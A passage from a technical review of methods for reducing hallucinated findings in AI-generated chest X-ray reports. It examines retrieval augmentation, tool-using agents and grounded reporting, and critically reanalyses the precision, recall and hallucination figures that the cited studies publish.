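*RA-RRG* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) retrieves short phrases, each about one finding. The team used Llama 3.1 70B to reduce the MIMIC-CXR training reports to 243,064 distinct phrases, leaving out comparisons with earlier X-rays. For each new image, the retriever produces 50 vectors, each with a probability that it represents a finding in the report. The system looks up the closest stored phrase for every vector whose probability exceeds 0.4. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) then turns the phrases into a report without receiving the image.

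Park and colleagues measured one kind of hallucination directly by searching the drafts for the comparison keywords that Ramesh and colleagues had compiled. "Unchanged" appeared in 0.03% of the drafts, compared with 24.4% for PromptMRG, an earlier system, and 73.5% for a version of RA-RRG that retrieved whole sentences. "Increased" remained in 19.1%, but about a third of its uses were in phrases such as "increased interstitial marking", which a single image can show. The large reduction came from cleaning the text beforehand, not from retrieval, since the sentence version also used retrieval and still produced "unchanged" in most of its drafts.

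The evidence is weaker for findings that an image can show. Using phrases instead of sentences raised recall on the CheXbert labels from 0.557 to 0.599 but left precision at 0.49. Park and colleagues nevertheless infer that their system fabricates less, because precision rose from 0.311 to 0.334 on RadGraph, a program that extracts clinical terms and their relations from reports. Two-thirds of the terms in the drafts still had no match in the reference reports.

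A more useful comparison is between the retrieved phrases and the final drafts GPT-4o wrote from them. Precision was 0.517 for the phrases and 0.519 for the drafts, and recall fell slightly, from 0.681 to 0.671. About 48% of the positive labels in the drafts therefore lacked support in the reference reports, but GPT-4o probably invented few of them, since most were already in the phrases. Some additions and deletions could cancel out in these totals. There is no version without retrieval for comparison, because GPT-4o would have nothing to write from.

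Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations of Medical Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested RadFM, a medical model from 2023, with and without retrieval. They asked it whether each X-ray showed a named condition, and took the correct answer from the reference report. With retrieval, RadFM also received the five most similar images and their reports. Its recall rose from 0.206 to 0.920 and its F1 from 0.381 to 0.721, which Chu and colleagues interpret as a reduction in hallucination. But its precision fell from 0.921 to 0.770, which means the share of "yes" answers that were wrong rose from 7.9% to 23.0%.

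The retrieved reports may not explain most of the gain. Similar images without text raised F1 to 0.705, almost as high as reports without images (0.711). The extra material may just have made RadFM more likely to answer "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the share of questions for which "yes" was correct.

Chu and colleagues then used these answers to correct draft reports. Their system collects the conditions named in the draft and in the retrieved reports, asks about each one, and has Llama 3.1 70B rewrite the draft to match the answers. This raised RadGraph F1 from 0.163 to 0.194. The baseline was the unrevised draft, so the improvement could come from asking a second time rather than from retrieval. RadGraph F1 also penalizes both false and missing findings, so a higher score cannot show whether the rewrite removed hallucinations.

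In *AR-RRG* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a detector draws boxes around eight kinds of suspected abnormality. For each box, the system retrieves three phrases from similar regions in past images. It also retrieves one complete report as a template. It then adds any condition that more than 60% of the ten most similar past cases had, even if the detector found no sign of it. A fine-tuned Mistral-7B writes the report from this material and the image.

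Zhang and colleagues write that retrieval eliminates hallucinations, but they infer this from clinical scores and one example. In the example, a version without detection or retrieval described abnormalities throughout both lungs, while the patient had an opacity only in the right upper lung. Adding the detector corrected this without any retrieval. Across the test set, F1 over the 14 CheXpert labels was 0.543 with detection alone and 0.548 with the template, then fell to 0.526 with the phrases. Borrowing conditions from similar patients raised it to 0.582, adding 1,087 correct labels and 625 false ones. For consolidation, this step added 11 correct labels and 33 false ones. Giving the report-writing model the image and fine-tuning it brought F1 to 0.630.

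Zhao, Xia and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation*, also rely on clinical scores. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a general model from 2023, using retrieved sentences about findings and rewards for agreeing with the reference report. Precision rose from 0.296 to 0.394 and F1 from 0.153 to 0.415. The rewards alone raised F1 to 0.282, so retrieval could account for only part of the gain.

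### The same X-rays with similar, mismatched and no reports

In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) counted false findings directly. They had LLaVA-1.5 write reports on 100 MIMIC-CXR studies, without further training, under three conditions. In the first, the model received only the X-ray. In the second, it also received the three reports whose images BiomedCLIP ranked as most similar. In the third, it received three reports deliberately chosen to share no labeled condition with the patient's own.

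Idoko and colleagues used CheXbert to label the drafts, the retrieved reports and the reference reports. They counted a finding as a hallucination if the draft affirmed it and the reference report did not. They called the hallucination retrieval-induced if the finding also appeared in a retrieved report. Retrieval-induced hallucinations are inherited errors in the terms used here.

| Measure | X-ray only | Similar reports | Mismatched reports |
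|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical F1 | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.043 |
| Hallucination rate | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Retrieval-induced hallucination rate | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Any finding shared with the retrieved reports | 0.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Omission rate | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Similar reports doubled LLaVA's F1 but also raised its hallucination rate from 0.32 to 0.80. In 55 of the 100 studies, they led LLaVA to include a true finding that it omitted without them. In 76, LLaVA included a false finding that appeared in one of the similar reports it was given. For study 51856263, the radiologist reported no abnormality, and LLaVA also reported none when it had only the X-ray. With similar reports it added a lung lesion, and with mismatched reports it added six false findings.

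Some overlap with the retrieved reports would happen by chance, because three full reports mention many findings. To estimate how much, Idoko and colleagues compared the drafts written from the X-ray alone with the reports LLaVA would have received in the other conditions. The overlap rate was 0.18 for both the similar and the mismatched reports. They subtracted this from 0.76 and 0.98 and attributed the remaining 0.58 and 0.80 to retrieval.

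That baseline is probably too low. Only 32 of the drafts written from the X-ray alone contained a false finding, so the chance rate could not have exceeded 0.32. Of those 32 drafts, 18 (56%) overlapped by accident. With similar reports, 76 of the 80 drafts with a false finding overlapped (95%). The difference is still substantial, but it is smaller than the difference between the raw rates.

The wording of the drafts is stronger evidence of copying. With similar reports, 95% of the drafts contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the reference. With mismatched reports, all did, and without retrieval, none did. The median longest run was 17 words and the maximum was 70. Besides stock phrases, LLaVA copied patient-specific findings into reports on other patients, including "right breast is absent" and "a large thyroid goiter as seen on prior CT".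 The second is also uninferable content, since LLaVA had received no CT scan.

### Why normal X-rays attracted abnormal reports

Of the 100 patients' X-rays, 28 had no labeled abnormality, but for 24 of these, at least one of the three most similar cases was abnormal. Idoko and colleagues conclude that BiomedCLIP responds mainly to anatomy and to how the technician took the image, and much less to disease. It may therefore rate the X-rays of a healthy person and a sick person of similar build, taken on the same type of machine, as more alike than those of two people with the same disease.

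The 24 out of 28 result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because most of the available cases were probably abnormal. If the retrieval pool had the same share of normal X-rays as the test set (28%), three cases drawn at random would all be normal only 0.28³ = 2.2% of the time. Random selection would then have given at least one abnormal report to about 27 of the 28 patients, slightly more than BiomedCLIP did. The practical risk is the same either way, and a hospital could reduce it by including more normal cases in its collection.

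Similarity between cases did not predict harm, which suggests that retrieving only very similar cases would not be a reliable safeguard. Idoko and colleagues divided the studies into four groups by how similar the closest retrieved case was. The rates of retrieval-induced hallucination, from the least to the most similar group, were 0.80, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.84. The similarity scores of the closest cases all fell between 0.860 and 0.979, so they were of little use for telling suitable cases from unsuitable ones.

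### How F1 and false findings rise together

LLaVA had a low hallucination rate without retrieval, but it missed most of the findings, so its F1 was only 0.201. A model that affirms few findings has few chances to hallucinate on this measure, and one that described every patient as healthy would have a rate of zero. Under the definition that Zou and colleagues use, that model's wrong denials would count as hallucinations.

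Retrieval gives such a model more findings to mention, both true and false, and F1 can rise as both increase. Both counts can be roughly estimated from the published precision *P* and recall *R*. For every 100 true findings, a system reports 100*R* correctly and adds 100*R*(1 − *P*)/*P* false ones. The table gives these estimates for three of the studies that report fewer hallucinations.

| Study | Version | Precision | Recall | Correct findings | False findings |
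|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | no retrieval | 0.921 | 0.206 | 21 | 2 |
| | similar images and reports | 0.770 | 0.920 | 92 | 27 |
| Zhao and colleagues | no retrieval or rewards | 0.296 | 0.163 | 16 | 39 |
| | retrieval and rewards | 0.394 | 0.436 | 44 | 67 |
| Park and colleagues | retrieved sentences | 0.492 | 0.557 | 56 | 58 |
| | retrieved phrases | 0.491 | 0.599 | 60 | 62 |

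These counts are approximate because the researchers average their scores in different ways. Still, both F1 and the estimated number of false findings rose in all three studies. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, even precision improved. These results don't show a reduction in hallucination, though a doctor might accept more false findings in return for far fewer missed ones.

Idoko and colleagues report that the omission rate fell from 0.80 to 0.74. If this rate is the share of findings missed, the fall is too small to explain a doubling of F1. The rate may instead be the share of drafts that missed at least one finding.

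Labeling software can also count correct findings as hallucinations. An earlier version of the evaluation by Idoko and colleagues used one vocabulary for the drafts and another for the reference reports. The program could not match "pulmonary edema" in a draft to the reference label "Edema", so it counted every correct mention as a hallucination. A system that found more cases of edema would therefore have appeared to invent more. They fixed this by running CheXbert on both the drafts and the reference reports.

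### Filtering reports by diagnosis

Idoko and colleagues also tested whether the labels of a retrieved report could show if it was safe to use. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of labels two reports share divided by the number that appear in either:

*J* = |*A*∩*B*| / |*A*∪*B*|.

Suppose a patient has an effusion and an enlarged heart, and the retrieved report describes an effusion and edema. The patient and the report share one label out of three, so *J* is 0.33. A threshold of 0.2 would let the report reach the writer, including the edema that the patient doesn't have, while a threshold of 0.4 would remove the whole report, including the correct effusion.

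| Rule for keeping a report | Reports kept | False findings available | True findings covered | Normal X-rays with no abnormal report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep all three | 3.00 | 2.18 | 60% | 4 of 28 |
| keep only the most similar | 1.00 | 0.99 | 33% | 13 of 28 |
| *J* at least 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 60% | 28 of 28 |
| *J* at least 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 47% | 28 of 28 |
| no label that the patient lacks | 1.28 | 0.00 | 27% | 28 of 28 |

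A threshold of 0.2 removed 61% of the false findings without losing any coverage of the true ones. However, the filter used labels from the patient's own reference report, which would not exist in practice. Filtering by agreement with the reference also removes disagreements almost by definition. Idoko and colleagues only counted what the remaining reports contained and did not have LLaVA write new drafts from them.

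A working system has to predict the labels from the X-ray. When Idoko and colleagues took the labels from LLaVA's draft, coverage fell to 16% because the draft mentioned so few findings. They suggest a dedicated classifier, which Song and colleagues had already built. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the label filter and the list of predicted labels in the prompt each improved F1 by a similar amount, and together raised it by about 11% over standard retrieval. They did not report a hallucination rate, so their results do not show how many false findings the filter removed.

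A system that relies on a classifier can also repeat the classifier's mistakes. *RADAR* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses one to choose which past cases to retrieve and to check the model's first draft. It keeps a sentence from the draft only if the classifier agrees with it, then looks for other findings in the retrieved reports. In one published error, the first draft correctly mentioned only an enlarged heart. The classifier wrongly predicted edema, the retrieved text described edema, and the final report included it. Hou and colleagues suggest that the model relied too much on the retrieved text, or had learned that edema often accompanies an enlarged heart.

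### Whether systems trained for the task avoid the problem

The experiment by Idoko and colleagues was small, and its conditions were unfavorable to retrieval. The retrieval pool had only 400 studies from 99 patients, and a larger one would probably contain better matches. The 100 test studies came from just 27 people, so many of the results are not independent. LLaVA-1.5 is an old general-purpose model with no training in writing radiology reports. A trained model might use retrieved text more selectively.

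Training reduces the benefit of ordinary retrieval. In *Fact-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Augmentation for Accurate Medical Radiology Report Generation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaVA on MIMIC-CXR and compared several retrievers. F1 over five common conditions was 0.496 without retrieval and 0.502 with BiomedCLIP, the encoder that Idoko and colleagues used. GLoRIA, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, lowered it to 0.476. Much of the doubling of F1 in the untrained model is therefore probably due to its weak starting point.

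Sun and colleagues got a larger gain by training a retriever to find reports that agree on clinical facts, which raised F1 to 0.602. When they used the patient's own reference report to pick the closest match from the training collection, F1 reached 0.972. Suitable reports evidently exist for most patients, and the report generator can make good use of them. But a generator that follows a good report so closely may also follow a bad one, and Sun and colleagues did not report a hallucination rate.

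Hou and colleagues found a similarly small benefit. Adding ordinary retrieval to their trained model gave about the same clinical scores as training it for longer. Their complete system raised F1 over 14 labels from 0.565 to 0.627, but a version without retrieved text reached 0.624. That version first listed the conditions it had identified, then wrote the report. Retrieval and the classifier's check helped more when rare conditions counted as much as common ones, raising F1 from 0.442 to 0.460.

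The best evidence on trained systems comes from *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports hallucination rates with and without retrieval. Its system uses the image to reduce the influence of retrieved text that does not fit it. On MIMIC-CXR, where outputs were judged against the reference report, adding this retrieval component alone raised F1 from 0.460 to 0.477, but it also raised the hallucination rate from 41.5% to 46.0% and the false-positive rate from 8.6% to 10.8%. The pattern that Idoko and colleagues found in untrained models therefore also occurs in a trained system, although the increase here was much smaller.

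Fan and colleagues reduced the hallucination rate to 39.1% and raised F1 to 0.483 by adding two more components. One adjusts how much weight the system gives to the image and the retrieved text in each case. The other predicts whether the report should mention a finding and, separately, whether the finding is present, absent or uncertain. So a system that uses retrieval can hallucinate less than one that does not, but here the reduction came from the added components rather than from retrieval. The result also depended on how the researchers weighted the two training objectives. With fixed weights, the hallucination rate was 48.1%.

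They also tested the complete system on 22 examinations from outside the public datasets, and physicians reviewed the drafts. The drafts contained unsupported comparisons with earlier X-rays in 9 cases, versus 20 for a baseline system, and unsupported statements about devices in 7, versus 15. Despite having fewer of these errors, the drafts were far from usable because they agreed very poorly with the clinical labels (F1 of 0.071).

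Among the favorable systems, RA-RRG gives GPT-4o no long passages about other patients to copy, because its phrase collection leaves out comparisons and most of the surrounding text. But GPT-4o doesn't receive the X-ray, so it cannot reject a wrong phrase, and the only protection is the accuracy of the retriever. The fall in precision with Visual RAG suggests that it has the same weakness as LLaVA. AR-RRG gives the image to the model that writes the report, which might help that model reject unsuitable text, but Zhang and colleagues trained it only on abnormal cases and did not report results for normal X-rays separately. None of the three teams tested its system with deliberately mismatched reports.

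## Comparisons with and without the outputs of image-analysis tools

The idea of giving a language model the results of image-analysis tools predates today's agents. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) mentions ChatCAD, a 2023 system that put classifier outputs into the prompt as text. As with retrieval, the clearest test would run the same report-writing model with and without the tools and count its false findings, but researchers often compare only general report scores.

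### Where EviAgent's gain comes from

EviAgent plans its work, calls tools, condenses their results and writes the report without further training of its language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It uses each tool's result to choose the next call. For example, if the classifier returns atelectasis, EviAgent may use the box-drawing tool to locate it. The classifier has the most influence because the later searches focus on the conditions it returns.

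Qi and colleagues removed one group of tools at a time and compared the results with those of Qwen3-VL-8B alone. The table shows their label-similarity score. To calculate it, they used CheXbert to turn the draft and the reference report into vectors over 14 conditions, then multiplied the vectors' cosine similarity by 100.

| Version | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert Plus | IU X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 26.1 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
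| Full EviAgent | 43.6 | 30.4 | 52.2 |
| EviAgent without the classifier | 23.1 | 27.5 | 43.1 |
| EviAgent without the localization tools | 43.0 | 29.9 | 51.5 |
| EviAgent without retrieval | 43.4 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.1 alone | 28.0 | 27.5 | 51.5 |

On MIMIC-CXR, removing the classifier lowered EviAgent's score from above the bare model's to below it. Qi and colleagues suggest that, without the classifier, the planner's early hallucinations led it to use the other tools to check for the wrong conditions, but they did not count hallucinations.

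The gain was probably so much larger on MIMIC-CXR because the classifier was trained on that dataset. It may have learned which findings the Boston radiologists tend to mention as well as how to recognize them. On CheXpert Plus, which comes from a different hospital, the full system gained only 3.1 points on a test set of just 234 reports. EviAgent's lead over GPT-5.1 also shrank, from 15.6 points on MIMIC-CXR to 2.9 on CheXpert Plus and 0.7 on IU X-ray. Gains at other hospitals should be closer to the smaller ones.

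Changing the language model made little difference. When Qi and colleagues replaced Qwen with GPT-5.1 in EviAgent and ran it on 500 reports and 500 questions, the average quality rating from an AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, rose from 6.89 to 6.95 out of 10.

Like F1, the label-similarity score can rise as a system adds false findings. Suppose each report's vector has a 1 for every condition the report affirms and a 0 for every other condition, and the reference report affirms an effusion and an enlarged heart. A draft that affirms only the effusion scores 1/√2 = 0.71, while a draft that affirms both conditions and a false pneumothorax scores 2/√6 = 0.82. The score also does not distinguish inherited errors from fabricated ones.

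The study's other automatic scores, which also measure overall agreement with the reference report, rose too. DeepSeek's rating of accuracy on MIMIC-CXR rose from 3.94 to 6.04. These increases could come from more accurate image reading, less fabrication, or both. More accurate image reading is the more likely explanation, because the gain depends so heavily on the classifier.

In *CogRad*, Khan, Maqsood and colleagues (2026) counted false findings only for their complete system. Its classifier estimates the probability of 14 conditions and suppresses the signals for unlikely ones before they reach the language model, LLaMA-2-7B. On CheXpert Plus, 44.1% of the findings in the system's drafts were absent from the reference reports, and the drafts missed 40.9% of the findings in the references. On IU X-ray, the rates were 43.7% and 43.9%. They evaluated versions without some components using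 only measures of text overlap, so the classifier's effect on false findings is unknown.

CogRad also has a verifier that scores each sentence of a draft and triggers a rewrite if any score is below 0.5. During training, however, the verifier learns to give every word a score near 0.9. The published training objective includes no examples of unsupported sentences, so the verifier seems unlikely to learn to recognize them.

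### When an agent checks its tools

In *CXRAgent* (Lou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the language model checks each tool's output before using it. The model, either GPT-4o or Qwen-VL-Max, restates the finding, lists visible signs for and against it, and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. If confidence is low, it can call another tool. The check consists only of instructions to the same model, so a model that misreads the X-ray may also misjudge the tool's output. The model also generates the list of signs, so it could invent them.

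CXRAgent's six tools are vision-language models, and some, including LLaVA-Rad and MAIRA-2, can write whole reports. These tools may fabricate findings themselves, so tracing a false finding to one of them does not establish that the tool misread the image.

Lou and colleagues added the tools, the validator and a final discussion among simulated specialists one at a time. The table shows accuracy at identifying the X-ray view, average accuracy over eleven question-answering tasks, and RadGraph F1 for full reports on MIMIC-CXR.

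| Model | Version | View | Eleven-task average | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | alone | 86.6% | 60.3% | 0.119 |
| | with tools | 83.6% | 63.0% | 0.207 |
| | with tools and validator | 86.6% | 65.4% | 0.215 |
| | full system | 87.7% | 67.0% | 0.243 |
| GPT-4o | alone | 79.0% | 59.9% | 0.112 |
| | with tools | 72.7% | 60.5% | 0.221 |
| | with tools and validator | 73.3% | 64.3% | 0.231 |
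| | full system | 74.0% | 66.3% | 0.251 |

Unchecked tools made both models worse at identifying the X-ray view. Lou and colleagues highlight that the validator restored Qwen's accuracy, but it recovered little of the accuracy GPT-4o had lost. Across the eleven tasks, unchecked tools lowered Qwen's accuracy on three and GPT-4o's on five.

CheXagent, one of the six tools, identified the view correctly in 97.5% of cases on its own. The agent must often have failed to call it or to follow its answer, so better tools alone would not have fixed the problem.

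Wrong tool outputs can also cause errors outside medicine. In *ToolGate*'s (2026) test on general images, a wrong tool output turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). An AI annotator decided which outputs were wrong, and two such annotators disagreed on 35% of the cases they labeled. *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026) describes a chest X-ray agent that learns to compare six tools and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The paper warns that the agent may inherit errors from the data behind its models.

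For full reports, most of CXRAgent's improvement came from adding the tools. GPT-4o with unchecked tools scored 0.221 on RadGraph F1, slightly below the 0.235 that LLaVA-Rad, one of those tools, scored alone. Five radiologists compared reports without knowing which system had written them. They rated CXRAgent more accurate than LLaVA-Rad in 50.8% of comparisons and less accurate in 42.8%. They rated LLaVA-Rad more complete in 45.8% of comparisons and CXRAgent more complete in 42.6%.

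Lou and colleagues published a case in which the validator missed an error, though they did not count hallucinations. LLaVA-Rad reported small effusions on both sides, while the radiologist had described an opacity at the left base that might reflect an effusion. The validator rated LLaVA-Rad's finding plausible, citing slight blunting of the angles between the ribs and the diaphragm, and the final report repeated it. In a separate test with one correct and three false diagnoses for each image, validation raised accuracy by only 1.9 to 5.7 percentage points.

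### Counting departures from the tool output

Lee, Yoon and Choi (2026), in *CXReasonAgent*, measured faithfulness directly. Their language model never receives the X-ray, so it cannot misread it. A program called CheXStruct measures the image, applies a clinical rule and returns the result. To assess heart size, for example, it calculates

cardiothoracic ratio = heart width / lung width.

A ratio below 0.50 is normal, and a ratio of 0.55 or more indicates an enlarged heart. Between those values, the conclusion depends on the direction of the X-ray beam. The language model selects the measurement needed to answer the user's question and explains the result.

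The benchmark has 1,946 dialogues covering twelve such tasks, with an average of 10.87 turns each. Gemini 3 Flash judges whether each answer addresses the question and agrees with CheXStruct's output. An answer that addresses the question but disagrees with the output counts as a hallucination. With Gemini 3 Flash as its language model, CXReasonAgent hallucinated in 0.3% of turns. Gemini 3 Flash hallucinated in 55.6% of turns when it read the X-ray itself.

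These two rates measure different abilities, because the agent only has to report CheXStruct's result, while the model working alone has to match it by looking at the image. In one published example, CheXStruct calculated a ratio of 0.42 and Gemini estimated 0.40. Both values indicate a normal heart, but such a mismatch could count as a hallucination. The 55.6% therefore includes both invention and misreading, while the 0.3% measures only how often the language model departs from the evidence it receives. Errors inherited from CheXStruct should also be rare in this benchmark, because a manual review found its evidence reliable in 1,198 of 1,200 cases.

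To study writing errors further, Lee and colleagues gave the same language model all of CheXStruct's output at once, instead of only the evidence relevant to each question. Faithfulness fell from 99.7% to 93.2%, although the underlying evidence was the same. Selecting the relevant evidence evidently prevents some errors that come from sorting through too much material. A fixed template, with the correct evidence already selected, was 100% faithful on a sample of 100 dialogues, but it fully answered only 97.4% of the questions. For example, it could list four measures of image quality without saying whether the image was good enough to interpret.

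The remaining errors include a clear fabrication. When a user asked for a measurement, Gemini retrieved an annotated picture, then stated numbers and units that appeared nowhere in the evidence or the conversation. The agent handled missing information better when the question was plainly outside its scope, withholding a conclusion on all 50 questions that required something unavailable, such as an earlier X-ray.

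The measured rate also depends on the judge. On 100 dialogues in which Qwen3-8B was the language model, Gemini 3 Flash rated 97.5% of answers faithful and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rated 91.7% faithful, so the estimated error rate was more than three times as high with GPT-6 Astra. The two judges agreed closely on the larger models' answers.

In a study of breast MRI, *Reading the Mask* (2026) reports a perfect faithfulness score for Llama 3.3 70B even after the researchers randomly shuffled the descriptions it was given. The form of the evidence mattered more, as a model given raw measurements instead of words had a hallucination rate of 48.1% and an omission rate of 84.7%, though this test used a smaller model. CXReasonAgent's tools return a conclusion with each measurement, which may help explain its low error rate.

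Full reports are probably harder to keep faithful than short answers, because readers expect comments on parts of the chest that the tools may not cover. *MIRROR* (2026) describes a system that gives its report writer a probability for each condition and up to three highlighted points on the image. One of the system's reports included two statements that would have required measuring the heart or locating the angles beside the diaphragm, which no tool had done. The same paragraph also contained supported findings, so a reader who checked one of those might wrongly trust the rest.

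### Removing false mentions of breathing tubes

*FactCheXcker* (Heiman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that a tool can reduce false findings. The system used image-analysis tools to check every mention of an endotracheal tube in reports from 11 models on MIMIC-CXR. If a classifier did not detect a tube, the system deleted the mention. Otherwise, another tool measured the distance from the tube's tip to the point where the windpipe divides, and the system used that measurement to correct the report.

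Heiman and colleagues counted a tube mentioned in an AI report as a hallucination if the radiologist's report did not mention one. Precision rose for all 11 models after correction, from an average of 0.49 to 0.65. The average distance error fell from 1.93 to 0.82 cm, although it rose for one model, RadFM. Radiologists reviewed 20 failures and found that the tools had identified the wrong tube in 60% of them, a perception error that carried over into the corrected reports.

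The published figures also give a rough indication of where each model's false mentions came from. On the test set, the classifier detected 99% of real tubes and wrongly detected one in about 6% of images without a tube. If a model's false mentions had nothing to do with the image, the classifier should therefore have upheld about 6% of them. The share it actually upheld can be estimated from precision before (*P*) and after (*P′*) the check:

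share upheld ≈ 0.99 × [(1 − *P′*)/*P′*] / [(1 − *P*)/*P*].

| Report-writing model | Precision before | Precision after | False mentions upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-CXR | 0.08 | 0.58 | 6% |
| GPT-4V | 0.20 | 0.58 | 18% |
| MedVersa | 0.73 | 0.80 | 67% |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 79% |
| CvT2DistilGPT2 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 94% |

LLM-CXR's false mentions appear unrelated to the images, as invented findings would be, though a very poor image encoder could produce the same pattern. The classifier agreed with nearly all of CvT2DistilGPT2's false mentions. The classifier and CvT2DistilGPT2 may both have mistaken another tube for an endotracheal tube, or the radiologist may have left out a tube that was there. An image-analysis tool is therefore likely to remove many invented findings but far fewer errors caused by misleading images.

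### Fewer false findings or fewer omissions

Heiman and colleagues checked a report only if it already mentioned a tube, so their system could not add one that the model had missed. When they ran the tools on every image, the system found more of the missed tubes, but precision dropped significantly. The classifier on its own has a precision of only 0.57. Using it to confirm a model's findings removes errors because a tube stays in the report only if both detect it. If the classifier can also add findings, its false positives enter the report.

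Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Perception-Reasoning Governance*, found a similar trade-off using marked regions of the image. They supplied anatomical evidence to six vision-language models, including LLaVA-Med and Qwen3-VL, without retraining them. A segmentation tool, MedSAM, outlined relevant regions. One method added each region's name and coordinates to the prompt. Another weakened the image information from everywhere else by multiplying the vector for each small patch of the image by

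*m* = 1 if the marked regions covered enough of the patch, and 0.1 otherwise.

On closed questions, such as whether a condition is present, adding the regions to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 1.9 percentage points across chest X-rays and other scans, and by about 1.3 points on chest X-rays alone. Random boxes lowered accuracy in a test with Qwen3-VL-8B, so the benefit seems to come from the correct locations and not just from a longer prompt.

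Hao and colleagues also had the models write reports on 490 X-rays and measured hallucination with CHAIR, the metric MedHEval also uses. With LLaVA-Med, weakening the unmarked areas gave a CHAIR score of 12.76%, the lowest of the methods they compared, but slightly reduced recall. This risk is predictable because an abnormality outside the marked regions becomes harder for the model to detect. Adding the regions to the prompt preserved recall better.

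Two existing methods, OPERA and PAI, increased hallucinations instead. OPERA, which changes how a model chooses its next word, had the highest recall, at 19.13%. PAI, which increases attention to the image, had the best CheXbert score, at 23.13%. Even OPERA's recall was low, so the low hallucination scores may partly reflect how few of the patients' findings the drafts mentioned. Hao and colleagues report that the largest reduction in hallucination across all the models and methods was about 35%.

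The table compares the six studies and lists the effect on omissions separately.

| Study | Evidence supplied | Hallucination measured directly? | Effect of the evidence | Effect on omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | classifier, boxes, outlines, retrieved reports | no | label similarity rose by 17.5 points on MIMIC-CXR and 3.1 on CheXpert Plus | not reported |
| Khan and colleagues | classifier probabilities, image regions | yes, against the reference report | unknown; 44% of findings were false in the full system | unknown; 41–44% of findings were missed in the full system |
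| Lou and colleagues | outputs of six vision-language models | no | RadGraph F1 roughly doubled | not counted; slightly less complete than LLaVA-Rad |
| Lee and colleagues | measurements and clinical rules | yes, against the tool output | 0.3% of turns, compared with 55.6% for the model reading the image | not measured for full reports |
| Heiman and colleagues | tube detector and measurements | yes, against the reference report | precision of tube mentions rose from 0.49 to 0.65 | could not restore missed tubes |
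| Hao and colleagues | names and locations of image regions | yes, against the reference report | fell by up to about 35% | slightly more when the method weakened unmarked areas |

Direct measurement is also uncommon in the wider field. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that researchers assess task performance more consistently than they assess whether outputs can be traced to evidence.

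The newest report-writing models in these tests date from late 2025, and their successors may need tools less or use them better. Even for GPT-5.1, the available results do not allow a direct comparison of hallucination rates with and without tools. Wang and Li found hallucinations in 71.1% of its outputs without tools, while Qi and colleagues ran it with EviAgent's tools but rated only the overall quality of its answers.

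## Reports that cite image regions and programs that check them

Agents receive marked regions before they write. In grounded reporting, the model usually writes a sentence first, then marks the place on the X-ray that the sentence describes. A doctor can check the marked area for the finding. This may make false findings easier to spot, but it does not mean that the model produces fewer of them.

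### How MAIRA-2 adds boxes

Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, introduced grounded reporting and a Microsoft model that performs it. They define a grounded report as a list of sentences, each describing at most one observation and followed by any boxes needed to mark its location on the image. "No pneumothorax" and "lungs are clear" need no box, and neither does an abnormality spread throughout the lungs.

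MAIRA-2 connects an image encoder to Vicuna 7B, an open language model from 2023. It adds 100 horizontal and 100 vertical coordinates to Vicuna's vocabulary, so the model can write a box as text by giving the coordinates of two opposite corners. Each new piece of output depends on earlier output, and each sentence comes before its box, so the box cannot influence that sentence but may influence later ones. Only 14% of the 510,848 training examples were grounded reports, and nearly all the others were ordinary reports without boxes.

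Bannur and colleagues tested the model on GR-Bench, a private set of 1,231 studies from US hospitals, and on 915 studies from *PadChest-GR*, a public collection. Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues (2024) built *PadChest-GR* from 4,555 studies at a Spanish hospital. GPT-4 split the reports into single findings and translated them. Fourteen radiologists then drew the boxes, with two working independently on each positive finding. They left 11.7% of these findings without a box, mostly diffuse ones such as low bone density.

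Where both radiologists drew boxes, the median intersection over union was 0.530. This measure divides the area that two sets of boxes share by the total area they cover. Even radiologists locating the same written finding therefore agree only moderately on its edges.

### What RadFact measures

Bannur and colleagues score grounded reports with RadFact. A language model, Llama 3 70B, checks whether the reference report supports each generated sentence, meaning that the sentence follows logically from it. A sentence's boxes are correct if at least 50% of their pixels lie inside the boxes of the reference sentences that support it. RadFact then calculates three kinds of precision:

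- Logical precision is the share of all generated sentences that the reference report supports.
- Grounding precision is the share of supported sentences with boxes whose boxes are also correct.
- Spatial precision is the share of all sentences with boxes that have both reference support and correct boxes.

RadFact calculates a matching recall for each precision score by swapping the roles of the generated and reference reports. Logical recall, for example, is the share of reference sentences that the generated report supports.

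Suppose a draft has ten sentences, all with boxes. The reference supports seven, and five of those seven have correct boxes. Logical precision is 7/10 = 0.70, grounding precision is 5/7 = 0.71 and spatial precision is 5/10 = 0.50. If the draft also had ten correct sentences without boxes, such as "no pneumothorax", logical precision would rise to 17/20 = 0.85. The other two scores would stay the same, and the draft would still contain three false findings.

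| MAIRA-2's score | GR-Bench precision | GR-Bench recall | PadChest-GR precision | PadChest-GR recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 74.1% | 72.8% | 56.0% | 51.4% |
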